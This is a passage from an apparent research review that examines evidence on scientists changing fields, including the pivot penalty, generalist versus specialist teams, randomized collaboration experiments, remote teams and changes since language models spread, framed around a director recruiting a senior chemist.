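This is impressive evidence that outsiders can succeed, but not evidence for pairing. An expedition's distance is the average distance between its authors' backgrounds and the journal. Two outsiders who are each at a distance of 0.8 score 0.8 together, but if one of them works instead with an insider who always publishes in that journal, the score is 0.4. The most distant expeditions must therefore consist mainly of outsiders, and a switcher who brings in an insider lowers the expedition's score on the measure for which Shi and Evans found the largest advantage.

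Their results also cover only expeditions that ended in publication, and outsiders may find it harder to publish. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers from outsiders and 100 from insiders, with ten excellent papers in each group. The editor accepts all the excellent papers, plus ten of the outsiders' other papers and forty of the insiders'. Half the outsiders' published papers are then excellent, compared with a fifth of the insiders', although the two groups wrote equally good papers. Hits in this analysis are the year's most cited papers, with no adjustment for field, so outsiders who move into heavily cited fields will also appear more successful.

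### Breadth in one person or across a team

If a project needs knowledge of two fields, a director can look for people who each know both or combine specialists who each know one. Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, compared interdisciplinary teams of only generalists with teams of only specialists. They divided science into 292 fields and called a scientist a specialist if at least half of her papers were in one field. They measured the disruption of each team's papers, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on.

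Teams of generalists were 31% more likely than teams of specialists to produce a paper among the 5% most disruptive, after adjusting for team size, year and members' average career length. If specialist teams did this 5% of the time, generalist teams would do it about 6.5% of the time. The combinations of journals in a team's papers also became more unusual as the team covered more fields, and this increase was steeper for generalists than for specialists.

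Risha and colleagues excluded teams that mixed generalists with specialists, so their comparison would not include a generalist newcomer working with a specialist in the new field. They also found that 77% of scientists remained either generalists or specialists throughout their careers. If breadth is that stable, generalists may well differ from specialists in other lasting ways, such as confidence or the freedom to choose their own problems. A specialist who became a generalist might then gain little of the generalists' advantage.

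Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, studied mixed teams. They used the text of biomedical researchers' earlier papers to measure how widely each person's work had ranged. As the average breadth of a team's members rose, the novelty and citations of its papers rose up to a point and then fell. Teams with a substantial share of both broad and specialized members produced the most disruptive papers and the most distant combinations of knowledge. They conclude that a few broad members should propose ideas, and specialists should question those ideas and fit them into what the field already knows.

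That explanation is plausible and close to the usual argument for pairing a newcomer with an insider. But Pelletier and Wirtz inferred it from publication records and did not observe who proposed or questioned ideas. How a team shares leadership may also matter, since Pelletier and Wirtz cite research in which more hierarchical teams produced less novelty. A researcher who changes field is also not necessarily broad. The eminent chemist who has spent thirty years on one family of catalysts is a specialist by this measure, even if she is new to the laboratory's subject, so pairing her with an insider would bring together two specialists from different fields.

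Evidence on the distance between team members is more relevant to that pair. Pelletier and Wirtz found that greater distance always went with more distant combinations of knowledge. Zheng, Li and Wang (2022), in *Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact*, measured the distance between co-authors' publication histories for 23 million papers, counting related fields as closer together. Teams with more varied expertise wrote more disruptive papers, but had no significant citation advantage after two years. After ten years, among teams of five or more, papers from the most varied fifth of teams averaged 31.0 citations, 40.9% more than papers from the least varied fifth.

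The long-run advantage was smaller in smaller teams. In engineering and mathematics, it was not significant and sometimes negative. Much alignment research is closer to engineering and mathematics than to the natural sciences, where the advantage was most consistent.

Cao, Pan and Evans (2025), in *Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation*, distinguish two kinds of difference between collaborators that a single measure of distance may conflate. They built a map of concepts from the language of millions of documents, then placed people on it according to their earlier work. Background diversity is the difference between collaborators' past experience. Perspective diversity is the difference between the directions from which they approach their joint project. Two people who are close together on the map have similar backgrounds. If their project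 lies between them, they approach it from opposite sides and so have different perspectives. If it lies far off to one side, they approach it from nearly the same direction and have similar perspectives.

In papers, patents, start-ups, films and Wikipedia articles, more perspective diversity predicted more success and more background diversity predicted less. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared one person's results across different teams. To reduce the problem of people choosing their own collaborators, they also compared Wikipedia articles by editors who had volunteered for a subject with work on the same subjects during campaigns that recruited contributors through banners. The results were similar, though writing an encyclopedia article is very different from running a research project. In simulations of research teams using language models, teams with high perspective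 diversity and low background diversity again did best, but another language model graded the papers, so this is weak evidence about human scientists.

A switcher and an insider usually have different backgrounds, and by this account their different perspectives have to overcome that handicap. The director may therefore do better to pair the chemist with a colleague who has some training in chemistry than with the colleague who has the longest record in the laboratory's subject. Author contribution statements from 89,575 papers suggest why. People who brought a new perspective to a team more often generated ideas and drafted the manuscript, while those who brought only a different background more often did marginal work such as editing. An insider with little in common with the chemist might end up correcting her terminology, which would waste ten years' experience.

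## Scientists who moved away from their earlier work

The director still needs to know how much the chemist is likely to lose by changing field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. Hill and colleagues measured how far 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 were from their authors' earlier work. Of the papers closest to that work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It persisted in large teams and in teams with new co-authors, which seems hard to reconcile with the finding that the American inventors recovered most or all of their loss when they worked with an expert in the new field.

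### Measuring the move

Pivot size compares the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited over the previous three years. Let *p* list how often the author's recent papers cited each journal, and *n* how often the new paper does. Then

pivot size = 1 − (*p* · *n*) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*n*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It equals 1 when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, which gives a pivot size of 0. It equals 0 when the lists have no journal in common, which gives a pivot size of 1.

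Suppose the chemist's recent papers cite a catalysis journal 30 times and a general chemistry journal 40 times. Her new paper cites the general journal 6 times and a journal new to her 8 times. With the journals in that order, *p* is (30, 40, 0) and *n* is (0, 6, 8). Their dot product *p* · *n* is 40 × 6 = 240 and their lengths are 50 and 10, so the pivot size is 1 − 240/(50 × 10) = 0.52.

If she soon writes a second paper with the same references, it scores only 0.39, because the first paper now counts as part of her past work. The measure therefore mostly captures a scientist's first work in a new area. A director who hopes to keep the chemist for ten years would rather know about her later work, such as her fifth paper.

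Hill and colleagues illustrate the scale with three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020. One, who had worked on a related coronavirus, scored 0.18. Another, who had worked on vaccines against HIV and influenza, scored 0.51. The third, who had published on the mathematics of urban crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. But one of the third researcher's earlier papers was about viral processes on networks, so the methods may have changed less than the journals did.

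Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who never changes subject can appear to be moving all the time. Pivot size is therefore probably a cruder measure in computing than in chemistry, which matters for alignment research because much of it appears at computing conferences. Hill and colleagues found the penalty in 93.5% of the 153 fields they tested. The three largest exceptions were all small computing fields, though the larger computing fields did show the penalty.

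### How large the penalty is, and what might explain it away

Papers with larger pivots also receive fewer citations on average, as well as producing fewer hits. Those with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. When scientists published in a different field, out of 22 broad fields, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that in recent years an increase of this size was associated with a chance of a hit that was about two percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 40%.

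There is no sign that large pivots offset a lower average with a better chance of extraordinary results. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the gap was wider at the more demanding thresholds. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues found that doctoral students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation records.

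Counting failed projects might make large pivots look even worse. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same were true of all papers, counting unpublished ones would reduce the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. Including projects that never produced a preprint would lower it further.

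The penalty also extends beyond scientists' opinions of one another. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2022), the working paper that preceded the article, found that later patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Patents with the largest pivots also had a 29% lower market value, which the researchers estimated from the movement of the owner's share price on the day the patent was granted.

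The anonymous reviewer who objected to the use of journals and raised the timing of rewards assessed an earlier version of this work for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the reviewer praised the work's data and breadth but thought it had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suspected that changes in journals' preferences might also explain the penalty.

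In the supplement to their published article, Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition is unlikely to be the main cause. The penalty also remained when they classified references into 154 fields instead of by journal, though only 5% of papers then had a pivot size above 0.5. Journal preferences are harder to rule out, because the penalty has grown over five decades and journals may have become less welcoming to outsiders in that time, although researchers may equally have become more specialized.

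The supplement does not really answer the complaint about neglected benefits, a complaint that applies to any study that counts citations. The hit rate compares papers only within their own field, so it ignores how much each field matters. A middling paper on an urgent problem may be worth more than a hit on a crowded one, and someone who recruits scientists to an urgent problem is counting on this.

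### The same scientist near home and far from it

Part of the penalty comes from differences between researchers who make large pivots and those who don't. Hill and colleagues examined papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had several papers in the same field and journal. Across all these authors, papers with a pivot size of 1 were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be hits than papers with a pivot size of 0. When they compared each author's papers only with one another, the gap was 4.1 points, so differences between authors account for nearly half of the raw penalty in this group.

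On the smaller estimate, raising pivot size from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers a scientist's chance of a hit by about 0.8 percentage points. That is one fewer hit in every 120 papers, a difference too small for a laboratory with a handful of recruits to notice.

The gap shrank by a further quarter, to 3.1 points, when Hill and colleagues compared an author's papers within a single journal, where she faces much the same readers each time. An insider's reputation may help explain that quarter. The remaining 3.1 points presumably have more to do with the work.

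For senior recruits, the obvious worry is that the penalty grows with experience. Across papers from 2010, it grew by 1.6% of its starting size with each year since the author's first publication, which makes it about half as large again after thirty years. But the same estimates show where the growth comes from:

| Years since first paper | Chance of a hit, pivot size 0 | Chance of a hit, pivot size 1 |
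|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 13.3% | 3.7% |

These figures come from a straight line fitted to a single year's papers, so they do not match the averages for 1970 to 2015. They suggest that experienced scientists do better than beginners when both stay close to their earlier work and about equally well when both move far from it, so experienced scientists have more to lose by moving.

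The penalty's apparent growth over a career may also be an artefact of comparing different people. When Hill and colleagues compared authors with themselves, and looked only at those with exactly five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine and 3.1 points from year ten. This decline is small enough to be due to chance. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports a similar trend. A biomedical researcher's papers received 25.7% more citations when her specialization rose by one standard deviation, and this reward shrank as her career went on but never turned negative.

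According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switched topic less than others in roughly the first twelve years of their careers and more than others afterwards. Perhaps established scientists are better at switching, or productive ones come to lead large groups that can work on several topics at once.

*Become a better you* remains the main contrary result. It reports larger gains for scientists who moved further. Besides the pull of fashionable fields, regression to the mean could explain this, because scientists whose early papers attracted few citations have more reason to leave and more room to improve. The paper also averages percentage changes, which overstates gains among scientists whose citations change a lot in either direction. If one scientist's citations double and another's halve, the average change is a gain of 25%,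 even though the two changes cancel out proportionally. Averaging can't fully explain the result, because scientists who moved further were also more likely to see their citations rise.

### Retractions and a pandemic

When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who were building on it have a reason to change direction that does not depend on how their own work is going. Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retractions to study such moves. They excluded scientists who had written the retracted papers, since they might suffer directly, and followed those who had only cited them. They compared these scientists with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year, matching the groups on how much they had published.

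Among the 18,505 scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and the chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. In the wider group who had cited one at least once, pivot size rose by 0.025 and the chance of a hit fell by 0.4 points. Scientists who had relied more on the retracted work moved further and had a larger drop in their chance of a hit, as one would expect if moving caused the drop.

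The size of the effect is much less certain. Dividing the fall in hits by the rise in pivot size, as the Michigan study did for inventors, implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 19 percentage points. That is more than four times the 4.1 points found by comparing papers by the same author, and most scientists have less than a 19 percent chance of a hit to begin with. The division assumes that a retraction harms people only by making them move. But a group that spent two years extending a false result loses those years even if it doesn't move, and readers may come to distrust the whole line of work.

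In 2015 a large project reported attempts to repeat 100 psychology findings published in 2008, and 64 of the attempts failed. In a smaller study, Hill and colleagues followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited the papers that failed. Their pivot size rose by 0.014 and their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. Scaled up, these figures imply that a full pivot would lower the chance by 112 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so the result may be random error. Failed replications may also have hurt these psychologists in ways unrelated to moving, which would violate the assumption behind the estimate.

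These shifts were also small. The rise of 0.037 is less than a fifth of the rise that typically accompanies a change of broad field, and nobody was recruited. The evidence from retractions makes it more likely that moving itself does some harm, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a volunteer would suffer.

COVID-19 drew scientists to a new subject. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new papers were about it. The median pivot size of that year's COVID papers was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. Since the papers were too recent to have many citations, Hill and colleagues scored each one by the share of its journal's earlier papers that had become hits.

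COVID papers appeared in better journals on average, as expected for a subject in demand, but larger pivots still carried a penalty. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots did worse than papers on other subjects with average or small pivots, so for many scientists the penalty cancelled the advantage of writing about COVID. The pattern held when Hill and colleagues compared a scientist's COVID papers with one another. However, only 59.5% of fields showed a penalty among COVID papers, compared with 89.5% among other papers from 2020. Some of those fields had few COVID papers, which makes their results erratic.

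Newcomers to a young field can still have a lot to catch up on, because a new subject can build on much older knowledge. When COVID-19 appeared, researchers who had studied coronaviruses for decades had a head start. The same may be true of alignment research, where recent questions build on older work in machine learning.

### A new co-author need not be an insider

Scientists who turned to COVID-19 seem to have looked for help. Their papers had 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields, an increase of 28%, and unusually many of those authors had never worked together before. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors published in better journals. But the penalty for moving away from earlier work remained within each kind of team, even after Hill and colleagues adjusted for team size, new co-authors, career stage, earlier impact and funding together.

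Hill and colleagues tested whether *new* partners remove the penalty, counting as new any co-author with whom the scientist had not published before. If the chemist brings along a student she has just trained in catalysis, the student counts as much as a colleague with ten years' experience of the laboratory's subject. The test therefore doesn't show that partners are no help to people who move. Arts and Fleming, by contrast, required the inventor's colleague to have a patent in the class the inventor was entering.

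The supplement contains no test of whether co-authors had expertise in the field the author was entering. Hill and colleagues did record each new co-author's main field and whether it matched the author's own, but they report no results on impact by this classification. Such results would not settle the matter anyway. A statistician who joins the chemist on a paper about brain imaging comes from a different field than hers, but he is no more an expert in neuroscience than she is.

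Hill and colleagues calculate a team's pivot size by averaging its members' pivot sizes, which also hides the effect of an insider. If the chemist's own pivot size is 0.9 and she works with another newcomer at 0.9, the paper scores 0.9. If she works with an insider at 0.1, it scores 0.5. Adding the insider therefore moves the paper to a part of the scale where hits are more common, and any benefit he brings will look like the benefit of a smaller pivot. Her paper is then compared with papers by two people who each moved a moderate distance, although she moved far and he hardly moved.

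The data could support a better test. One could take scientists with a pivot size above, say, 0.8, and compare each one's papers that include an insider with her papers that have the same number of authors but no insider. An insider would be anyone who had already published several papers on the subject. The problem that insiders choose promising projects would remain, but the comparison would at least address whether having an insider matters beyond the number of authors. The two existing studies don't contradict each other. Hill and colleagues show that working with others does not in general eliminate the penalty for moving, and Arts and Fleming show that for inventors, working with specialists in the new field goes with a smaller penalty.

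*Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examines the habits of successful scientists who take up new topics. It covers 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The researchers grouped each physicist's papers into topics by the references the papers shared. On average, 63% of a physicist's repeat collaborators worked with the physicist on only one topic, compared with 45% when the researchers shuffled the joint papers at random.

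An existing collaborator had an 11% chance of joining a physicist's next new topic, or 25% if the two had published together in the previous two years. The chance was higher if their joint papers had been highly cited, and this difference was larger for highly cited physicists. These physicists and their collaborators had also shared more references before they first worked together.

So highly cited physicists tend to enter new topics with strong partners they already know. This is nearly the opposite of the pairing the director imagines, because an old partner may be just as new to the topic. Trust and a common vocabulary may matter more than knowledge of the field, which would fit the finding by Cao and colleagues that teams do better when their members have similar backgrounds. But working with old partners may have nothing to do with these physicists' success. Prominent physicists have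 prominent colleagues, and two people who have just written a successful paper together will naturally want to collaborate again. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether physicists did better in new topics when they worked with an old partner.

### What the furthest papers lack

The best reason to think a specialist in the new field would help is that papers by scientists who have moved far from their earlier work tend to have little of the familiar base that Uzzi and colleagues found in the most successful papers. Hill and colleagues found that papers with larger pivots tended to combine sources that rarely appear together anywhere in science, but were also much less conventional.

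An insider knows that familiar base. He can tell the chemist which earlier results her idea depends on and which method reviewers will expect, and he may notice that her surprising finding comes from a known fault in the instrument. It is a natural inference that he would supply what her papers lack, but nobody in this research observed an insider doing any of these things.

Another result in the supplement weakens the inference. If large pivots failed because they lacked conventional sources, the penalty should mostly vanish among papers that are equally conventional. Hill and colleagues checked this with papers from 2010. Among those in the middle 2% for conventionality, a full pivot was still associated with a 10.6 percentage point lower chance of a hit. Adjusting for novelty and the remaining differences in conventionality reduced this gap only to 10.1 points. In the broader middle half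 of papers, conventionality made almost no difference after adjusting for pivot size.

A shortage of familiar sources seems to be more a symptom of the difficulties of changing field than their cause. A specialist who only added the standard references would probably achieve nothing. If he helps, it must be through knowledge that a reference list doesn't record, such as which experiments are worth running. Alternatively, the difficulties may be ones he can't remove, such as the months a chemist spends learning the new field, or the old projects and students that still take up half her week.

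### Since language models spread

Hill and colleagues' data end in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A newcomer can now ask a language model many of the questions she would otherwise have asked a colleague, which might make changing fields easier and specialist partners less necessary.

Scientists do seem to be moving more. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2022, 30.4% of them published in a field that was new to them. By 2025 the share was 35.5%, whereas the earlier trend would have led to about 29%. Average pivot size fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose modestly to 0.242, only slightly above its 2011 level. The rise was concentrated among established scientists, whose pivot size went from 0.223 to 0.256, while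 that of junior scientists hardly changed. These values are far below the median of 0.60 in Hill's data, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

These scientists still collaborate, and the share of papers with at least one collaborator from another field rose from 70.1% to 76.0% over the same three years. Like a new co-author, such a collaborator may or may not know the field the author is entering.

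Limited evidence suggests that language models replace some of what partners provide. Zheng, Hong and colleagues used the wording of papers to estimate how much scientists relied on AI to write them. Among heavier users, the breadth of a scientist's own work depended less on the breadth of her collaborators, and the connection weakened further after 2022. But the connection was already weaker for these scientists before 2022, and they were already exploring more fields than others. People who like to explore widely on their own may simply be more likely to take up new tools. Wording is also only indirect evidence of whether a scientist used a model to learn a field.

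Other evidence suggests less change. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five disciplines and found that most trends from before 2023 continued. The main exception in collaboration was computer science in Asia, where teams began to grow faster. Individual researchers could still be moving more, because a discipline's mix of topics can stay the same while researchers switch between them.

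*Risky Business*, an article from the physics research funder FQxI, describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ones. This finding need not conflict with the rise in pivots. A biologist who takes up a popular branch of engineering is new to the field, but thousands of people already work in it, so she should have no trouble finding a specialist.

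## What kind of partner works

Even in a field with thousands of specialists, the chemist has to find one who wants to work with her. The director can at least introduce her to people, and the evidence on introductions is better than publication records. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which a lottery determined which researchers met.

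### A lottery for rooms

The school offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance. People who understand the scanners rarely treat patients, so the work needs both kinds of expertise. Each application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening meetings in early 2012, which drew about 400 researchers.

The organisers drew lots to place each person in one of four rooms. For 45 minutes half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all the participants. People in different rooms therefore had the same written information about one another as people who shared a room, but much less chance to talk.

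Applications were due about a month later. Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied together, compared with 33 (about 0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at 75%. About eleven of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so the meetings produced roughly eight extra partnerships. With so few, the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in some versions of the analysis and only at the looser 10% level in others.

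The extra applications seem to have come from people who already had a subject in common. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs had proposed work in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology, compared with 9 of the 33 other pairs. Dividing these counts by the number of possible pairs of each kind gives the following rates of joint application:

| | Different rooms | Same room |
|---|---|---|
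| Same clinical area | 0.38% | 1.33% |
| Different clinical areas | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Sharing a room more than tripled the rate for pairs in the same area and made no visible difference for pairs from different areas. With counts this small, a modest effect on the second group could go unnoticed, but not one as large as the effect on the first.

Researchers who shared a clinical area could still have different training. About half of all possible pairs consisted of an imaging specialist and a clinician, and such pairs submitted about half of the joint applications, whether the two had been in the same room or not. Meeting therefore helped these mixed pairs about as much as others. The scanner physicist and the neurologist in such a pair may both study strokes, and each has expertise the other lacks. For the chemist, the equivalent would be a colleague who already works on her problem but uses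 different methods.

Existing ties mattered more than the meeting did. Only about a fifth of possible pairs worked at the same hospital, but 32 of the 52 joint applications came from such pairs. Pairs who had published together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, an earlier version of the research, reports that meeting had a larger effect on previous co-authors. If so, the meeting helped partly by reminding colleagues of each other.

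Participants were matched for a short meeting by lottery, but they then chose whether to work together. The experiment therefore shows that such a meeting can start a partnership. It can't show whether the partners did better research than they would have done apart, because the pairs who chose to apply together may have differed from those who didn't.

*A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* has the same limit, because it gave researchers a chance to find partners without assigning them any. Ninety-five early-career researchers entered a lottery for a week of intensive group work, and those who won places later reported submitting more grant proposals.

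Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018), in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, came closer to randomizing the joint work itself. At the University of Florida, they matched similar research communities and chose between them at random. In each chosen community, they offered funding to two researchers who had not worked together for three years. However, they picked the pair whose collaboration would most shorten the chains of acquaintance in the community, and neither researcher had to be new to the other's field.

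### Six years later

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) tracked the publications of 306 of the Harvard participants from 2013 to 2018. On average, sharing a room during the evening of introductions had no detectable effect on how many papers a pair wrote together, though the evening may have helped some people apply for a grant.

The participants had also worn electronic badges, which recorded when two people faced each other at close range for at least a minute. From these records, Lane and colleagues estimated that an actual conversation led to about 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer for pairs in the same area. It hardly affected pairs with no overlap.

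The director has only weak evidence for choosing a colleague who shares part of the chemist's background rather than all of it. The margin of error for the partly overlapping pairs runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more, and these pairs were only 1.9% of the total. A pair usually fell into this group because one person's proposal covered two clinical areas and the other's covered one of them. Only about 4% of proposals covered two areas. If the share was similar among the 306 scientists followed, about thirteen people account for all of the roughly 300 partly overlapping pairs, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

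A few prolific partnerships also dominate the count of joint papers. The average pair wrote 0.031 joint papers, with a standard deviation of about 1, which implies that a typical joint paper came from a pair who wrote about thirty together. The results could therefore shift considerably depending on where the lottery happened to put these partnerships. Lane and colleagues report that adjusting for the characteristics of each pair did not change their findings, which is some reassurance, but the findings still depend on a small number of partnerships.

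The estimates for conversation have the same weakness as the Michigan estimates for inventors. Sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by only about 13 percentage points, so the method multiplies the effect of sharing a room, and any error in it, by about eight. The danger is visible in the citation results, where Lane and colleagues found that people in the same area cited each other less after talking. They suggest rivalry as the reason, and it may be real, but their model predicts that conversation took such pairs from 0.9 citations of each other's work to minus 2.2, which is impossible.

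The evidence on learning is somewhat firmer, because the group that benefited was a third of all pairs. Librarians and computer programs label biomedical papers with standard keywords, so Lane and colleagues could count the keywords that one scientist had used before the meeting and the other used only afterwards. Among pairs who had shared between 3 and 11 keywords beforehand, talking raised the proportion of keywords that passed between them from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new keywords per scientist. Pairs with fewer keywords in common showed no clear gain, perhaps because they could not follow each other, and neither did pairs with more, perhaps because they had little left to learn.

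The short-term results favour a partner in the same area, and the long-term results a partner with some overlap. Lane and colleagues attribute the difference to the deadline. With a month to write an application, people turn to someone who needs no explanations, whereas over six years they have time to learn a colleague's terminology. This is plausible, and it suggests that the chemist may learn most from someone other than the colleague she gets on with best in her first week.

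### Sharing the lead

An insider can lead a project with the newcomer or only assist. Both arrangements are common at large research facilities, such as those that produce intense X-ray beams. Visiting scientists compete for time on a machine, and in-house scientists who know it well help them to varying degrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 273,109 papers from 76 such facilities in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*. A visitor only partly resembles a field switcher, because the in-house scientists' expertise is in the machine, and she may have worked on the paper's subject for decades.

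Papers seldom state who led the work. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort 95,014 statements of authors' contributions into leading and supporting roles. They trained a second program to predict these roles from facts such as an author's position in the author list and career length. The second program scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it misjudged a fair number of authors. In-house scientists who helped but were not listed as authors count as absent.

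Zhang and colleagues used the same test of novelty as Uzzi and colleagues. After adjustment for subject, year, team size and the background of the visiting leaders, the predicted share of novel papers was 35.8% for teams with no in-house author, 35.9% for teams in which in-house scientists took part but did not share the lead, and 37.9% for teams in which they shared it. Joint leadership was thus associated with about two more novel papers in every hundred. This difference remained when Zhang and colleagues compared papers from the same facility, but it did not hold in every subject. In the health and life sciences, the share of novel papers was at least as high when in-house scientists only took part as when they shared the lead.

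Among American inventors who patented in a new field, working with an expert partner was associated with slightly less novelty, which raises the worry that insiders make newcomers conventional. Zhang and colleagues' finding that papers co-led by in-house scientists were more novel is mildly reassuring. But a machine specialist may simply add citations to instrument journals, which would raise the novelty score without any new idea. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that in-house scientists may choose to co-lead projects that were already unusual, and they did not examine whether the novel papers were good.

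The results for newcomers are more useful to the director. Zhang and colleagues separated visiting leaders who had published with a facility's staff before from those who had not. Their coefficients imply the following differences in the odds of a novel paper, compared with a team that has no in-house author and whose leaders have never had one:

| Visiting leaders | No in-house author | In-house scientist takes part | In-house scientist co-leads |
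|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier paper with staff | baseline | +43% | +35% |
| Earlier paper with staff | +43% | +39% | +53% |

Visitors who had never worked with the staff wrote much more novel papers when they had an in-house co-author, and it made little difference whether that person led. Visitors who had worked with the staff before wrote equally novel papers with or without an in-house co-author, though slightly more novel ones when an in-house scientist shared the lead.

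Zhang and colleagues conclude that experienced visitors need a deeper partnership than beginners do. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that a visitor learns most of what she needs from her first collaboration and retains it. Another possibility is that scientists who ever work with facility staff are more adventurous to begin with. If the simpler explanation is right, the chemist could keep control of her first project and still get most of the benefit of working with an insider, which would suit an eminent scientist used to running her own laboratory.

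### How many insiders

Zhang and colleagues predicted that novelty would be highest in teams that balance visitors and in-house scientists and lower in teams where either group dominates, and their main analysis found this pattern. Novelty peaked when in-house scientists made up about 46% of the team, at about 7% above its level in teams with none. This advantage disappeared when their share exceeded 92%. Among team leaders alone, the peak came when about 30% were in-house.

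The rise is better supported than the fall. When Zhang and colleagues compared papers only within the same facility, the curve for the whole team was no longer statistically significant, although they report that this test confirmed all their hypotheses. The peak also moves to about 64% if the analysis adjusts for the first author's background instead of that of all the visiting leaders, and to about 90% if it adjusts for the last author's. A curve that peaks at 90% is hardly an inverted U, since it rises over most of the range. The curve for leadership was only weakly supported within facilities, and it disappeared when the analysis used the full novelty score instead of dividing papers into novel and not novel.

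Teams with some insiders tended to produce more novel work than teams with none, but it is unclear how many insiders are too many, so it would be a mistake to treat 46% as a target. The question hardly matters for a pair of one chemist and one colleague, because the share can only be half.

### Near or far

The best-matched specialist may work in another city. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of disruptive papers, which later work tends to cite without also citing their sources, fell from 28% for teams in one place to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

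Most of that gap reflects differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues compared authors with themselves and adjusted for field, period, team size and other characteristics, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point (a fall from 20.4% to 19.5%), but citations rose with distance. A director choosing between a well-matched colleague abroad and a poorly matched one down the corridor should not base the choice on these figures.

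Distance seems to matter more for what partners do together. Lin and colleagues analyzed the contribution statements on 89,575 papers and found that the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time in teams based in one city and 51% of the time in remote teams. They were about equally likely to perform experiments in both. The chance that two authors both helped to conceive the research was 34% in single-city teams and 28% in remote ones.

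The drop was larger for unequal partners. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation records both helped to conceive the research 33% of the time, and each tenfold difference between their records lowered this by about two percentage points. In teams based in one city, the difference had almost no effect. An eminent recruit and a young specialist are unequal in this way, so if they work in different cities, the specialist is more likely to end up running analyses for a project whose central idea he had no chance to question. His most useful contribution may be to say in the first month that the idea won't work, so he needs to be there while the recruit is forming it.

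Partners may not need to live in the same city if they can visit each other, and a travel budget costs much less than moving a laboratory. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* reports that when travel between scientists' locations became cheaper, collaborations among the newly connected scientists rose by about 50%, and projects that combined knowledge from different subfields became more common. The scientists did not set the fares, so this is better evidence than a comparison of teams that chose to work close together or far apart.

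### How long a partnership lasts

Lasting partnerships are mostly local and take time to form. In *Team careers in science*, Chowdhary, Gallo and colleagues (2024) searched the publications of about four million scientists for groups who had written together far more often than chance would explain. They found 511,550 such groups, 75.8% of them based at a single university. Groups of three took 4.6 years on average to go from the first paper by any two members to the first by all three. Nearly 45% of pairs kept publishing together for at least five years.

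Only about 3% of these groups kept entirely to one discipline, but few combined people whose disciplines were mostly different. Groups whose members were more alike formed faster and lasted longer, and their papers were cited more than those of equally broad groups whose members differed more. This agrees with the Harvard results on grant applications and with Cao and colleagues' finding that similar backgrounds help.

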